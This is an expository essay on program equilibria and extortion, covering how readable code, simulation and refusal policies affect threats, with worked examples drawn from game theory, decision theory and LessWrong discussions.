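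The row player's designer might prefer a program that cooperates only on equal terms, but the column player's program would then defect because the texts differ, leaving her with at most 0. Since 0.2 is better than 0, she has no reason to switch, and the pair is an equilibrium. The column player could take even more. If he defects with probability *q*, she gets 2 − 3*q*, which stays at or above 0 as long as *q* is no more than two thirds. When *q* is two thirds, he gets about 2.67 and she gets 0.

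Keeping only the efficient equilibria, those in which neither player could get more without the other getting less, would exclude mutual defection but not the lopsided deal. That deal is efficient because the row player can get more than 0.2 only if the column player gets less than 2.6.

### Alice, Bob and the button

In a program game between Alice and Bob, Alice's program decides whether to press the button, and Bob's decides how much of his $10,000 to pay her. Alice can press it no matter what Bob does, so his security level is −10,000 and hers is 0.

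Peace, in which Bob pays nothing and Alice doesn't press the button, gives (0, 0) and meets the condition. Agreements in which Bob pays $1,000 or $9,999 and Alice doesn't press the button also meet it. In the $1,000 agreement, Bob's program pays if Alice's text matches its own and pays nothing otherwise, while Alice's program leaves the button alone if the texts match and presses it otherwise. Bob's designer can't save the $1,000 by submitting a program that refuses to pay, because Alice's program would read it and press the button.

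The result still holds under rules more favorable to Bob, which fix the demand at $1,000 and let Alice press only after he refuses. Bob can then guarantee that he loses no more than $1,000, which raises his security level to −1,000, but peace and the $1,000 payment are both still equilibria.

Some equilibria are wasteful as well as unfair. Bob could pay $5,000 and Alice could still press the button half the time, which would give her 4,750 and him −7,500 on average. Both payoffs are above the security levels, so the theorem allows this too.

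The mechanism that enforces cooperation therefore also enforces extortion, and the theorem doesn't determine which will occur. Nor does it guarantee that the designers will reach one of these equilibria. If Bob's designer submits the text for peace and Alice's submits the text for a $1,000 payment, the texts differ, so Bob's program pays nothing and Alice's presses the button. Settling on one equilibrium is a bargaining problem that the theorem doesn't solve.

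### Would it help if commitment were voluntary?

Tennenholtz's players cannot choose whether the other side can read them. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) makes this optional. Its players choose commitment devices, each of which picks an action in response to the other player's device. A device could be a lawyer with known habits, a contract or a newspaper advertisement.

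A device has to respond to the other device, not to the action it produces. Otherwise, two shops could each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices would satisfy both advertisements. A promise to match any competitor's posted price avoids this problem because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement.

A player who doesn't want to commit can use a neutral device, which plays one fixed action that the other side's device can't see. This doesn't prevent Bob from being punished, because Alice's device can still detect that he hasn't committed and can press the button for that reason alone. The same is true in Kalai and colleagues' example of a divorce, where each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. If one spouse comes without a lawyer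 and means to cooperate, the other's flexible lawyer still responds aggressively.

Kalai and colleagues' model sustains more payoffs than Tennenholtz's because its players can toss a coin together. In one of their games, two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one does, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0; if neither does, both get 0. A fair coin toss over who fights would give each player 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs can only randomise separately. If each fights with probability *p*, each gets an average of 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 3⅛.

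To make the joint toss work, each device contains a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. Each player draws the number at random when choosing a device. If the two lotteries match, the devices add the numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If the result is below one half, the first player fights. Otherwise, the second does. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is, so neither player can bias the toss by choosing their own number. If the lotteries don't match, both devices play their fallback actions, which the players have drawn from their punishing strategies.

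Lotteries only add equilibria. Everything that Tennenholtz's programs can sustain in a two-player game, including Bob's payments, is still available.

### Reading can lower the security level itself

Security levels are calculated on the assumption that the punisher has to guess what a randomising opponent will do. In another of Kalai and colleagues' games, a trend setter and a copier each choose one of two styles. The trend setter gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match. She can guarantee herself an average of 2 by choosing at random, as long as the copier can't see her choice. If his device could read it, he would match her every time and she would get 1. Kalai and colleagues leave such devices out of their model.

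*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) lets players submit any computer program, including one that never stops. Each step of computation reduces the player's payoff by a tiny fraction, and a player whose program never stops gets nothing. The programs can't randomise, but the players can randomise over which program to submit. If a program finds that its opponent has deviated from the agreed text, it simulates the opponent to learn which action it will take, then chooses the most harmful reply.

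These programs can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs above the new, lower floor. Every payoff pair this adds to Kalai and colleagues' result leaves at least one player below the old security level. In such games, readable code strengthens the punisher because the target can no longer protect herself by being unpredictable. This makes no difference in Alice and Bob's case, because pressing the button is the worst thing Alice can do to Bob whatever he has chosen.

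### Contracts that refer to each other

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) replace programs with contracts written in a formal language. Each contract's action depends on the other contracts, which it takes as input in the form of code numbers. According to Fortnow, these contracts can express conditions that no computer program could check, and the results also cover more than two players.

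When the players have complete information about the game, a folk theorem again holds for these contracts. When some players have private information, such as what a deal is worth to them, Peters and Szentes find that contracts generally sustain fewer outcomes than a central planner could achieve by designing the rules for everyone. Private information can therefore prevent some agreements, but this result does not specifically rule out extortionate ones.

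### What simulation can enforce

The programs used to prove the folk theorem compare each other's source text, which makes them fragile. Cooper and colleagues show that sturdier programs, which simulate each other, can sustain the same agreements if they share a source of random numbers. They can then reach every payoff pair strictly above the security levels, including pairs that require a joint lottery. Without shared random numbers they reach fewer pairs, because a simulation is only a sample of what the opponent might do.

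Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game about trust. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability *q*, it earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars on average. When *q* is one quarter, it earns $2.25, more than the $2 it would earn by always returning $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2's average earnings become (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*). This never exceeds $2, so player 2 can't gain by cheating.

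Alice would have the same problem. Suppose that her program simulates Bob's once and presses the button if the simulation refuses. Bob's designer could make his program refuse with probability *q* and hope that the simulation happens to show a payment. If she demands *D* dollars, his average loss is

10,000*q* + *D*(1 − *q*)².

For demands of up to $5,000, this loss is smallest when *q* is 0, so Bob does best to pay every time. Above $5,000, he does better to refuse sometimes. With two simulations, the limit rises to about $6,667, and it approaches $10,000 as Alice's program runs more. Simulation limits how much she can extort, but her original demand of $1,000 is well below that limit.

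Simulating programs can also sustain the lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs need no shared random numbers in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is such a game, because the other side's cooperation always adds 3 to a player's payoff and the player's own cooperation always subtracts 1. Exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain in other games is an open question.

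In a second version of the trust game, player 2 can return $4 or $2. Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns each amount with roughly equal probability. Player 1 then gets about $3, hardly more than by keeping the money, and player 2 gets nearly all the gain. Oesterheld's earlier, less capable simulating program, which sees only the opponent's last move, can't sustain such a one-sided deal.

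### What separates punishing defection from extortion?

A program that punishes defectors and a program that extorts money both follow the rule "unless you do what I want, I will do something that you dislike", so the form of the code doesn't distinguish punishment from extortion.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann tries to distinguish trade, extortion and retaliation using a default option, which he tentatively defines as what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. Trade makes both parties better off than under the default. In extortion, one party demands something and threatens to make the other worse off than under the default if it refuses. Retaliation also harms the other party, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative it did.

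Applied to the two examples, the definition gives different verdicts.

| | Under punishment | Under the default | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player in the lopsided deal** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Bob, paying $1,000** | −10,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The row player has accepted a hard bargain, since she does slightly better than the default, in which both players pursue their own payoffs and defect. Bob is a victim of extortion because he does worse than the default, in which Alice would have no reason of her own to press the button. The folk theorem guarantees each player only the figure in the first column. Extortion in Baumann's sense is possible only if the first and second columns differ, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they are the same.

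### Is the default arbitrary?

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questions whether the default can distinguish blackmail from trade. Once Bob faces a threat, being left alone is no longer an option. He can choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, and a buyer who needs something urgently might face the same two figures. If only the remaining payoffs count, Alice's offer not to press the button is as much a favour as any other. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be a name for situations where our intuition tells us not to cooperate. The advice "don't respond to blackmail" would then rely on that intuition for the hard part, which is recognising blackmail.

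One commenter on the post proposes distinguishing blackmail from trade by asking what the other party would do if it did not regard you as someone who responds to incentives. By this test, a bystander who demands $1,000 from you before pulling a drowning child out of a pond is blackmailing you if he would have rescued the child anyway, and trading with you otherwise. Another commenter objects that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined.

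In a program game, the default can be defined as the action that is best for the party making the demand when the other side's program ignores its opponent's code. The default is clear if the same action is best against every such program. Alice, for example, does best to leave the button alone whether Bob's program always pays or never pays, and the column player does best to defect against both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Chicken has no clear default, because the best response is to swerve if the other driver never swerves and to drive straight on if the other driver always does. The commenters raised a similar case, firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. One of them likened this to Chicken and concluded that when neither side backs down, both are in effect blackmailing each other.

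The test also gives a threatener a reason to change its own preferences. If Alice came to enjoy destroying Bob's money, pressing the button would become her default, and her threat would look like an offer to refrain. The commenter who proposed the test noticed this and replied that Alice would not have changed her preferences unless she had expected Bob to respond to incentives. For a program game, this suggests judging the default by the designer's original payoffs rather than the goals she writes into the program.

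Another reply is that paying blackmailers gives others a reason to look for ways to harm you, while accepting good trades gives them a reason to bring you things you want. As one commenter puts it, you want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick you. This still compares the present situation with an alternative, but the other party could really have chosen that alternative. Bob would clearly prefer Alice to leave him alone. Whether the row player would prefer to be left alone depends on what she would get if the column player found another partner, which the payoff table leaves out.

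Retaliation is harder to separate from extortion, because the same weapon can be used for both. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. But Bob's button also lowers Alice's security level from 0 to −2,000. If she can send him money, the folk theorem then allows equilibria in which she pays him up to $2,000. Baumann warns that building up counterthreats may look no different from preparing threats.

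He also doubts that the default always identifies extortion correctly. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion by his definition if a pure egoist would not have helped, yet most people benefit from living under such a law. He suggests that the distinction may depend on whether the practice makes the average agent better or worse off. That could explain why people tolerate retaliation and condemn extortion, but the answer depends on the whole society, so a program can't determine it by reading its opponent's code.

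A designer who wants her program to refuse extortion and still accept trades must give it some test of this kind. A program that rejects every unequal deal turns down the row player's 0.2 and gets 0, while one that accepts anything better than the punishment pays Alice.

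## When does reading the target's code make a threat pointless?

The folk theorem allows both peace between Alice and Bob and a payment of $1,000, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. The argument that readable code should lead to peace relies on a refusal policy, a commitment never to pay under threat. If Bob's program has one and Alice can read it, she would gain nothing from a threat and so has no reason to test the policy, though it would cost Bob $10,000 if she did.

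People who discuss decision theory online sometimes state as a general rule that nobody can blackmail a rational agent whom they can simulate accurately. Whether the rule holds depends on how the threatener uses the information and how the target responds to that.

### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave a careful version of the argument twenty years before Tennenholtz's paper on program games. He imagined people who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, and who are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another. Cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make everyone transparent.

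In such a world, Parfit argues, someone would benefit from becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. Everyone would believe him, so he could demand the largest share of whatever they produced together. A ruthless threat-fulfiller could even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included. Their defence is to become "threat-ignorers", who ignore threats even when they know that doing so will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would know that the threat would fail and that he would then harm himself by carrying it out.

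This depends on Parfit's explicit assumption that the threat-fulfiller will carry out a threat even if doing so harms him, but won't make one if he expects that to be worse for him. Parfit admits that this assumption may occasionally fail, which is the risk a threat-ignorer takes.

In a program game, Parfit's threat-fulfiller would make selective threats, threatening only those whose code shows that they would pay. An unconditional threatener makes the threat and carries it out after a refusal, regardless of the target's code. Parfit's premise rules out unconditional threateners, but Alice's designer could write such a program even if it can read Bob's code.

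### Selective and unconditional threats

The following example uses Baumann's payoffs with a short list of programs that doesn't come from any published source. Alice's designer can submit a program that never threatens, one that threatens unconditionally or one that threatens selectively. Both threatening programs press the button if Bob refuses. Bob's designer can submit a program that pays under threat or one that never pays. Neither designer sees the other's choice before submitting. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

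| | Bob pays under threat | Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice never threatens** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice threatens unconditionally** | 1000, −1000 | −500, −10000 |
| **Alice threatens selectively** | 1000, −1000 | 0, 0 |

The selective threat earns Alice as much as the unconditional one if Bob pays and saves her $500 if he doesn't, so her designer should prefer it unless she is certain that Bob will pay. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that he won't, the unconditional threat earns $985 on average and the selective threat earns $990. The selective threat *weakly dominates* Alice's other two programs, the unconditional threat and never threatening, which means that it never does worse than either of them and sometimes does better.

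Bob's designer can work out that, against a selective threat, a program that pays loses $1,000 and a program that never pays loses nothing, so he submits the refusal policy. Alice's program reads it and makes no threat. This works as long as Alice's designer prefers not to lose $500 for nothing.

However, it is also an equilibrium for Alice to threaten unconditionally and for Bob to pay. If Bob pays, Alice would earn no more with a selective threat, so her designer gains nothing by switching to one.

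Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises has a matching equilibrium in the program game. If each player's program takes that player's equilibrium action whatever its opponent's code says, the programs are in equilibrium, no matter which other programs the designers could have submitted. "Threaten, and execute if he refuses" with "pay" is a Nash equilibrium when nobody can read any code, and so is "never threaten" with "never pay", so readable code cannot remove either one.

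Readable code can change which programs a designer has reason to choose. Whether Bob's designer should make Bob refuse depends on what he expects from Alice. If he is sure that she will use one of the two threatening programs, he should make Bob refuse only if the chance that it is the unconditional one is below one in ten. The same threshold applies to a threat that Alice might not carry out.

### A third program for Bob

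So far, only Alice's selective program uses what it reads. Suppose Bob's designer can also submit a program that pays only unconditional threateners. This program tests Alice's code by running it against a program that never pays. Bob's program pays if Alice's code still threatens, and refuses otherwise.

| | Bob pays under threat | Bob never pays | Bob pays only unconditional threateners |
|---|---|---|---|
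| **Alice never threatens** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice threatens unconditionally** | 1000, −1000 | −500, −10000 | 1000, −1000 |
| **Alice threatens selectively** | 1000, −1000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice's selective program and Bob's new program each run the other, but they don't get stuck in a loop. Alice's program runs Bob's to check whether it would pay. Inside that simulation, Bob's program runs Alice's against a program that never pays. Alice's program makes no threat there, so Bob's program classifies it as a selective threatener and refuses to pay. Because the simulation ends in a refusal, Alice's program doesn't threaten Bob.

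Bob's new program weakly dominates his other two. Compared with always paying, it saves him $1,000 against a selective threat. Compared with never paying, it saves him $9,000 against an unconditional one. A careful designer would choose it for the same reason Alice's designer chose the selective threat. But extortion then works again, because Alice's best reply is now the unconditional threat. Bob pays, and she earns $1,000, while her other programs would earn nothing.

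Peace is still an equilibrium, since a selective threat and a refusal policy remain best replies to each other. But Bob's designer no longer has a reason to submit the refusal policy, because the new program does just as well against a selective threat and also protects him against an unconditional one. That protection makes it safe for Alice to threaten unconditionally.

Similar reasoning also leads to extortion when neither program can react to the other's code. Alice can then only threaten everyone or no one. For Bob, a policy of paying if threatened weakly dominates refusing, because it costs him nothing if she makes no threat and saves him $9,000 if she does. So Bob pays when neither program can react to the other, refuses when Alice's program can react to his, and pays when his program can react to her program's reaction.

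Adding programs to the list can change the result again. Suppose Alice's designer could submit a program that threatens any program that would pay an unconditional threatener. It would threaten Bob's third program, which would mistake it for a selective threatener because it doesn't threaten programs that never pay. Bob's program would refuse, and Alice's would press the button. The refusal policy would lose nothing against Alice's new program, so the third program would no longer weakly dominate it. Alice's designer would have little reason to submit such a program, since the selective threat never does worse, but Bob's designer might not want to risk $10,000 on that assumption. Programs that pay with some probability would lengthen the list further.

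Whether transparency defeats threats depends on which programs the designers may submit. Duclaux and colleagues define program equilibrium relative to a fixed set of admissible programs. The question of what happens when players condition on each other's conditions is older than program games. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Howard with first studying conditional commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games in 1971, under the name "metagames".

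### The baron and the countess

Any target that reads Alice's code and gives the best reply to it will pay only unconditional threateners. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes such a target, based on his understanding of a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, presented at a workshop.

A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it became public. The baron can reveal it or keep silent, and the countess can pay him 10 or nothing. The baron chooses among four tactics, each of which specifies what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. To compare them, he imagines adopting each one in turn and assumes that the countess will know which one he has adopted.

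| The baron's tactic | The countess's best reply | Baron, countess |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Keep silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10, −10 |

He picks the last tactic, blackmail, and she pays. How much revealing the affair would hurt him doesn't matter, because he expects never to reveal it.

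The baron and the countess have exchanged source code, but the exchange has not protected her. Armstrong attributes this to the baron's "superior epistemic vantage". The countess treats his tactic as something she cannot influence, and he knows that she does, while his tactic depends on what she will do. Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as fixed while the other was adjusting it.

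The countess pays because of the way Armstrong wrote her program. If he had written one that never pays, the baron would have found that blackmail gets him −100 and silence gets him 0. The model shows that a target who takes the threatener's tactic as given is open to extortion even when both sides can read each other's code, but not that a target has to take it as given. Armstrong notes that the two programs may fall into infinite loops and do badly against agents in general.

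He also considers whether the countess's brother, an archduke, could protect her by announcing that he will shoot the baron if the baron adopts blackmail or the tactic of revealing everything. This works if the baron takes the archduke's rule as fixed, just as the countess took the baron's. The archduke's rule depends on which tactic the baron chooses, so it can deter him before he threatens anyone.

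### Does it matter who commits first?

The first question in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* was what would stop the countess from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. Another commenter answered, as Schelling might have, that whoever commits first wins. If all commitments are public, a threat from the baron therefore proves that the countess hadn't already made that commitment.

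Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the site, replied that neither of two agents with source code commits first, because an agent's code already determines what it will do in every situation, including those it hasn't met yet. The agent may reveal a commitment at some point, but the commitment was already in its code. The countess's code may also make her disregard certain signs that the baron has committed himself, so his acting early need not bind her.

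Others in the discussion defended the ordinary talk of committing "first". One took it to mean that the other party learns of the commitment before making its own. Another argued that an agent who wishes it had committed can act as if it had. The baron would find this policy in the countess's code and see that blackmail would fail.

Nesov's point fits a program game well, because the designers submit their programs without seeing each other's, so neither Alice nor Bob can claim to have committed first. Without that claim, Bob can't argue that Alice must accept his refusal policy as a fact, and neither can Alice argue this about her threat. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* notes that Schelling's early work on bargaining is similarly ambiguous, since it doesn't make entirely clear whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

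Order matters again if one designer can publish a program before the other has written one. Even with Bob's third program available, the best program to publish first is the refusal policy for Bob's designer and the unconditional threat for Alice's. Both designers therefore have a reason to hurry.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

The best-known defence of refusal in this literature is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In one of their cases, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1 million, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it starts. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay. Should a target who receives the blackmail letter pay?

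A target that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay. It chooses as though it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure runs, including in the blackmailer's prediction. The blackmailer sends the letter only to agents it predicts will pay, so the target never gets the letter and loses nothing, whereas an agent whose procedure pays gets the letter and loses $1,000.

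This depends heavily on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the blackmailer misjudges any target with probability *e*. A target who refuses gets the letter by mistake with probability *e* and loses 1,000,000*e* on average, while a target who pays loses 1,000(1 − *e*) on average. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 1 in 1,001. Bob's possible loss is only ten times the demand, so refusing is better for him if a selective threatener misreads him less than 1 time in 11. The more harm a threatener can do relative to her demand, the more accurately she must read her target before it is safe to refuse her.

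The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls recommendations like this one "insane". He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay, because the threat already exists and refusing will not undo it.

Parfit accepts part of each position. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and one forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave ends this by making himself someone who ignores threats, in a way the master can see, which Parfit considers rational. Then the master momentarily forgets about the change and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in this case.

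*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that there is no sharp line between decision theory and game theory whenever a predictor acts on what an agent would do in some other situation, and that this explains why some decision theories can look irrational when events take an unlikely course.

The designer of a program chooses the whole program before anyone makes a threat, so she can judge it by how well it does against the programs it might meet, without settling whether the slave's last act was rational. She still has to ask whether the threat depends on her program's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it does, since their blackmailer targets only those who would pay. In terms of Alice's programs, they have fixed the selective threat in advance, and never paying is the best reply to it.

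A comment on the LessWrong post *Quantum Suicide, Decision Theory, and the Multiverse* argues that the case for never paying applies only when refusing to pay would prevent the blackmail. If the blackmail comes regardless, the target's policy has no effect on the threat. The commenter compares this to facing a rock with "Defect" written on it, against which even PrudentBot defects. A target that applies this rule case by case refuses selective threateners and pays unconditional ones, as Bob's third program does. Alice's designer then has a strong reason to make Alice threaten unconditionally.

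### Commitments to ignore commitments

The commenter who first asked about the countess suggested a way to close this loophole. She could give in to blackmailers who would have threatened her even if she were certain to refuse, except those who became that way, or were made that way, in order to exploit her. Alice's designer chooses the unconditional threat because Bob's third program gives in to it. A program with this exception would refuse Alice, so her designer would have no reason to choose that threat.

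The exception depends on why Alice's designer wrote the program, which the code may not show. Two designers could write identical code for an unconditional threat, one to make money and the other because she enjoys destroying things. Bob's designer can still rely on the exception if he knows that Alice's designer cares only about money, but if he doesn't know her motives, he has to guess whether it applies.

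Threateners can also commit to ignoring a target's refusal to give in. Parfit says the slave on the island could free himself only because the master had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore any such change in him. If the master had made that threat, the slave's becoming a threat-ignorer would have led to the explosion. Parfit adds that a threat-ignorer could count as a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. Alice's program can ignore refusal policies, Bob's can ignore programs that ignore refusal policies, and either designer can add another layer. But if Alice's program threatens no matter what it reads and Bob's refuses no matter what it reads, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000.

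Some people conclude that neither commitment has a logical advantage, since each consists in ignoring what the other side does. Others reply that threatening people who never pay is a bad policy, because the threatener loses something every time and gains nothing. This is true of the threats that fail, but Alice's designer is hoping that Bob's designer won't submit a program that refuses to pay.

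Whether this is a good bet depends on what Bob's designer is likely to write. Let *r* be the probability that Bob's program never pays, and *d* the probability that it pays only unconditional threateners. Compared with the selective threat, the unconditional threat loses Alice $500 if Bob never pays, gains her $1,000 if he pays only unconditional threateners, and leaves her no better or worse off if he pays everyone. The unconditional threat is therefore better when 1,000*d* > 500*r*, or when *d* is more than half of *r*.

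Bob's designer cannot defend a refusal policy in this way, because paying only unconditional threateners does at least as well as never paying against each of Alice's three programs. To prefer never paying, he has to believe that his choice influences the choice of Alice's designer, either because she will read his program before writing her own or because she can predict how a designer like him thinks. Alice's designer has to believe instead that he will take her program as given and choose the best response to it. If both are wrong, Bob refuses to pay and Alice presses the button.

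Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* divides decision theories in a similar way. An agent that considers only the effects of its act will give in to a threat that is credible enough. An agent that also considers how its decision is linked to the threatener's prediction should refuse, provided that refusing makes the threat sufficiently less likely. Baumann adds that an "updateless" agent, which chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned what situation it is in, might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. He leaves open how the usual ways of making commitments work between such agents.

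In formal work on simulation, the ability to simulate doesn't always help the target either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can lead such agents to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

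## Does it pay an agent to be recognisable?

A refusal policy protects Bob only if Alice can recognise it. So far Alice has had only one target, but most threateners can choose among many, and the value of openness to one target depends on the others. Baumann writes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a threatener risks less if most of the population gives in, and that threats are pointless if nobody does.

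### Payers, refusers and the one-third threshold

Suppose Alice faces 100 targets in Bob's position and has a button for each. Payers give her $1,000 when threatened, and refusers never pay. Whenever a target refuses, she presses the button for that target, which costs her $500 and the target $10,000.

If Alice can't tell payers from non-payers, she gains on average from threatening them all only if more than a third are payers, the same threshold as for a single Bob who might or might not pay. If she can read their code, she threatens only the payers and never has to press a button.

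| | Alice can't tell who pays | Alice can read who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Half of the targets pay** | Payers lose $1,000, refusers lose $10,000 | Payers lose $1,000, refusers lose nothing |
| **A fifth of the targets pay** | Nobody loses anything | Payers lose $1,000, refusers lose nothing |

If Alice can't read her targets' code and half of them would pay, she earns $250 per target by threatening everyone, and she destroys $500,000 belonging to refusers. Readable code saves each refuser $10,000 and makes no difference to the payers. If only a fifth would pay, threatening everyone would lose her $200 per target, so without readable code she threatens no one. Readable code then makes no difference to the refusers, but it lets her identify the payers, who lose $1,000 each. Alice gains from being able to read the code in both cases.

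The one-third threshold changes with the ratio of what the threatener can gain to what she can lose, which *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, lists as one of three conditions for extortion to work well. If Alice demanded $9,500 and payers still paid, she would need only 5% of the targets to be payers, and hidden payers would be safe only if almost all targets were refusers. If every target had the counter-button from Baumann's example, which raises the cost of carrying out a threat to $2,500, she would need 71% of them to be payers when demanding $1,000.

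### If each target can choose whether to be read

Suppose Alice can read a target's code only if the target lets her. If half of the targets would pay, every target who would refuse has a reason to show her their code. Once they do, Alice can infer that anyone who keeps their code hidden would pay.

If only 20 of the 100 pay, nobody needs to open their code. But suppose more than 40 refusers do so anyway. Payers now make up over a third of the targets whose code is still closed, so Alice starts to threaten all of those targets. The other refusers quickly open their code too, which identifies the 20 payers even though they have revealed nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

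All of this assumes that reading a target's code costs Alice nothing. If it costs her $100 per target, it is worth doing only when between 10% and 80% of the targets pay. Below 10%, she would find too few payers to cover the cost. Above 80%, it is better for her to threaten everyone and accept a few refusals, so the refusers lose $10,000 each even though anyone can read their code.

### What payers learn when Alice spares a refuser

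A LessWrong post, *Blackmail, continued*, uses plea bargaining in the United States to show another way open refusal can fail. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally have to bring someone who refuses the deal to trial. A defendant who announces that she will refuse therefore makes herself a target for trial instead of protecting herself.

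If all the defendants could read each other's minds and reasoned perfectly, punishing a refuser would achieve nothing, because they would know that her punishment has no bearing on how prosecutors treat payers. Otherwise, as one commenter points out, payers who see refusers go free may conclude that they would go free too if they refused. So for refusers to be spared, prosecutors must be able to recognise them and also to show payers that they can tell the difference.

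The same problem could lead Alice to press the button on someone she knows will never pay. Pressing it costs her $500, and each payer this deters from refusing is worth $1,000 to her, so she expects to gain if it has a better than even chance of deterring one payer. A refuser's safety therefore depends partly on how well the payers understand Alice's reasons.

The commenters disagreed about whether a small minority can protect itself. One thought that 10 refusers among 1,000 payers would still be vulnerable. Another replied that the proportions don't matter if the refusers can credibly distinguish themselves. In Alice's case, either could be right, depending on the cost of reading code. Reading all 1,010 targets' code would save her ten wasted executions, or about $5 per target, so she would do it only if it cost less than $5 per target. A third commenter suspected that an ordinary prosecutor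 works like a short script that threatens many charges and pursues them all if the defendant won't plead guilty. Nothing the defendant signalled would change what such a script does.

An agent's code is a better guide than its past behaviour to whether it gives in to threats. A doctor in the same discussion describes relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless he sends a fairly healthy patient to a nursing home. He says he doesn't give in, but he has sometimes done what the relatives wanted because it was medically right, and he worries about the signal this sends. The relatives see only that they threatened him and got what they wanted, while someone who could read his decision procedure would see his reasons.

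### Payers who pose as refusers

Payers would like Alice to mistake them for refusers. They can't fool her if she reads the complete code they run, because a program that refuses every threat is a refuser. But if she relies on something easier to copy, such as an announced policy, payers can use it to pass as refusers.

With 50 refusers and 50 payers, up to 25 payers can falsely announce a refusal policy without risk. Payers are then at most a third of those who have announced one, so Alice has no reason to test the announcement. One more pretender would make it profitable for her to threaten the whole group. The real refusers would then lose $10,000 each, ten times what each pretender would lose.

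Friedman describes the same kind of balance between honest people and liars in *The Rational Bully*. If everyone were honest, employers would have no reason to check, and a moderately good liar could earn an honest worker's wages while also profiting from cheating. As liars become more common, people check more, and lying becomes less profitable.

A costly signal can distinguish refusers from payers who pretend to be refusers. Quillien gives the usual condition, that the signal's benefit minus its cost must be greater for honest signallers than for liars. If Alice would otherwise threaten everyone, being recognised as a refuser is worth $10,000 to a refuser and $1,000 to a payer, so a signal that costs $1,500 would separate them. But a designer who could still choose would rather submit a payer, at least if it will face only one threat, because paying costs $1,000, less than the signal. Readable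 code avoids this problem because a refuser can show it cheaply and a payer can't fake it.

### Gauthier's translucent agents and Frank's blushers

Long before the work on program equilibrium, philosophers and economists asked whether an agent benefits from having a visible disposition. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Straight maximisers always do what is best for themselves at the time. Constrained maximisers cooperate with those who would cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. If intentions are fully visible, constrained maximisers do better, because they cooperate with each other and nobody can exploit them.

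According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people often predict each other well enough to count as "translucent", though nobody holds that they are fully transparent. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

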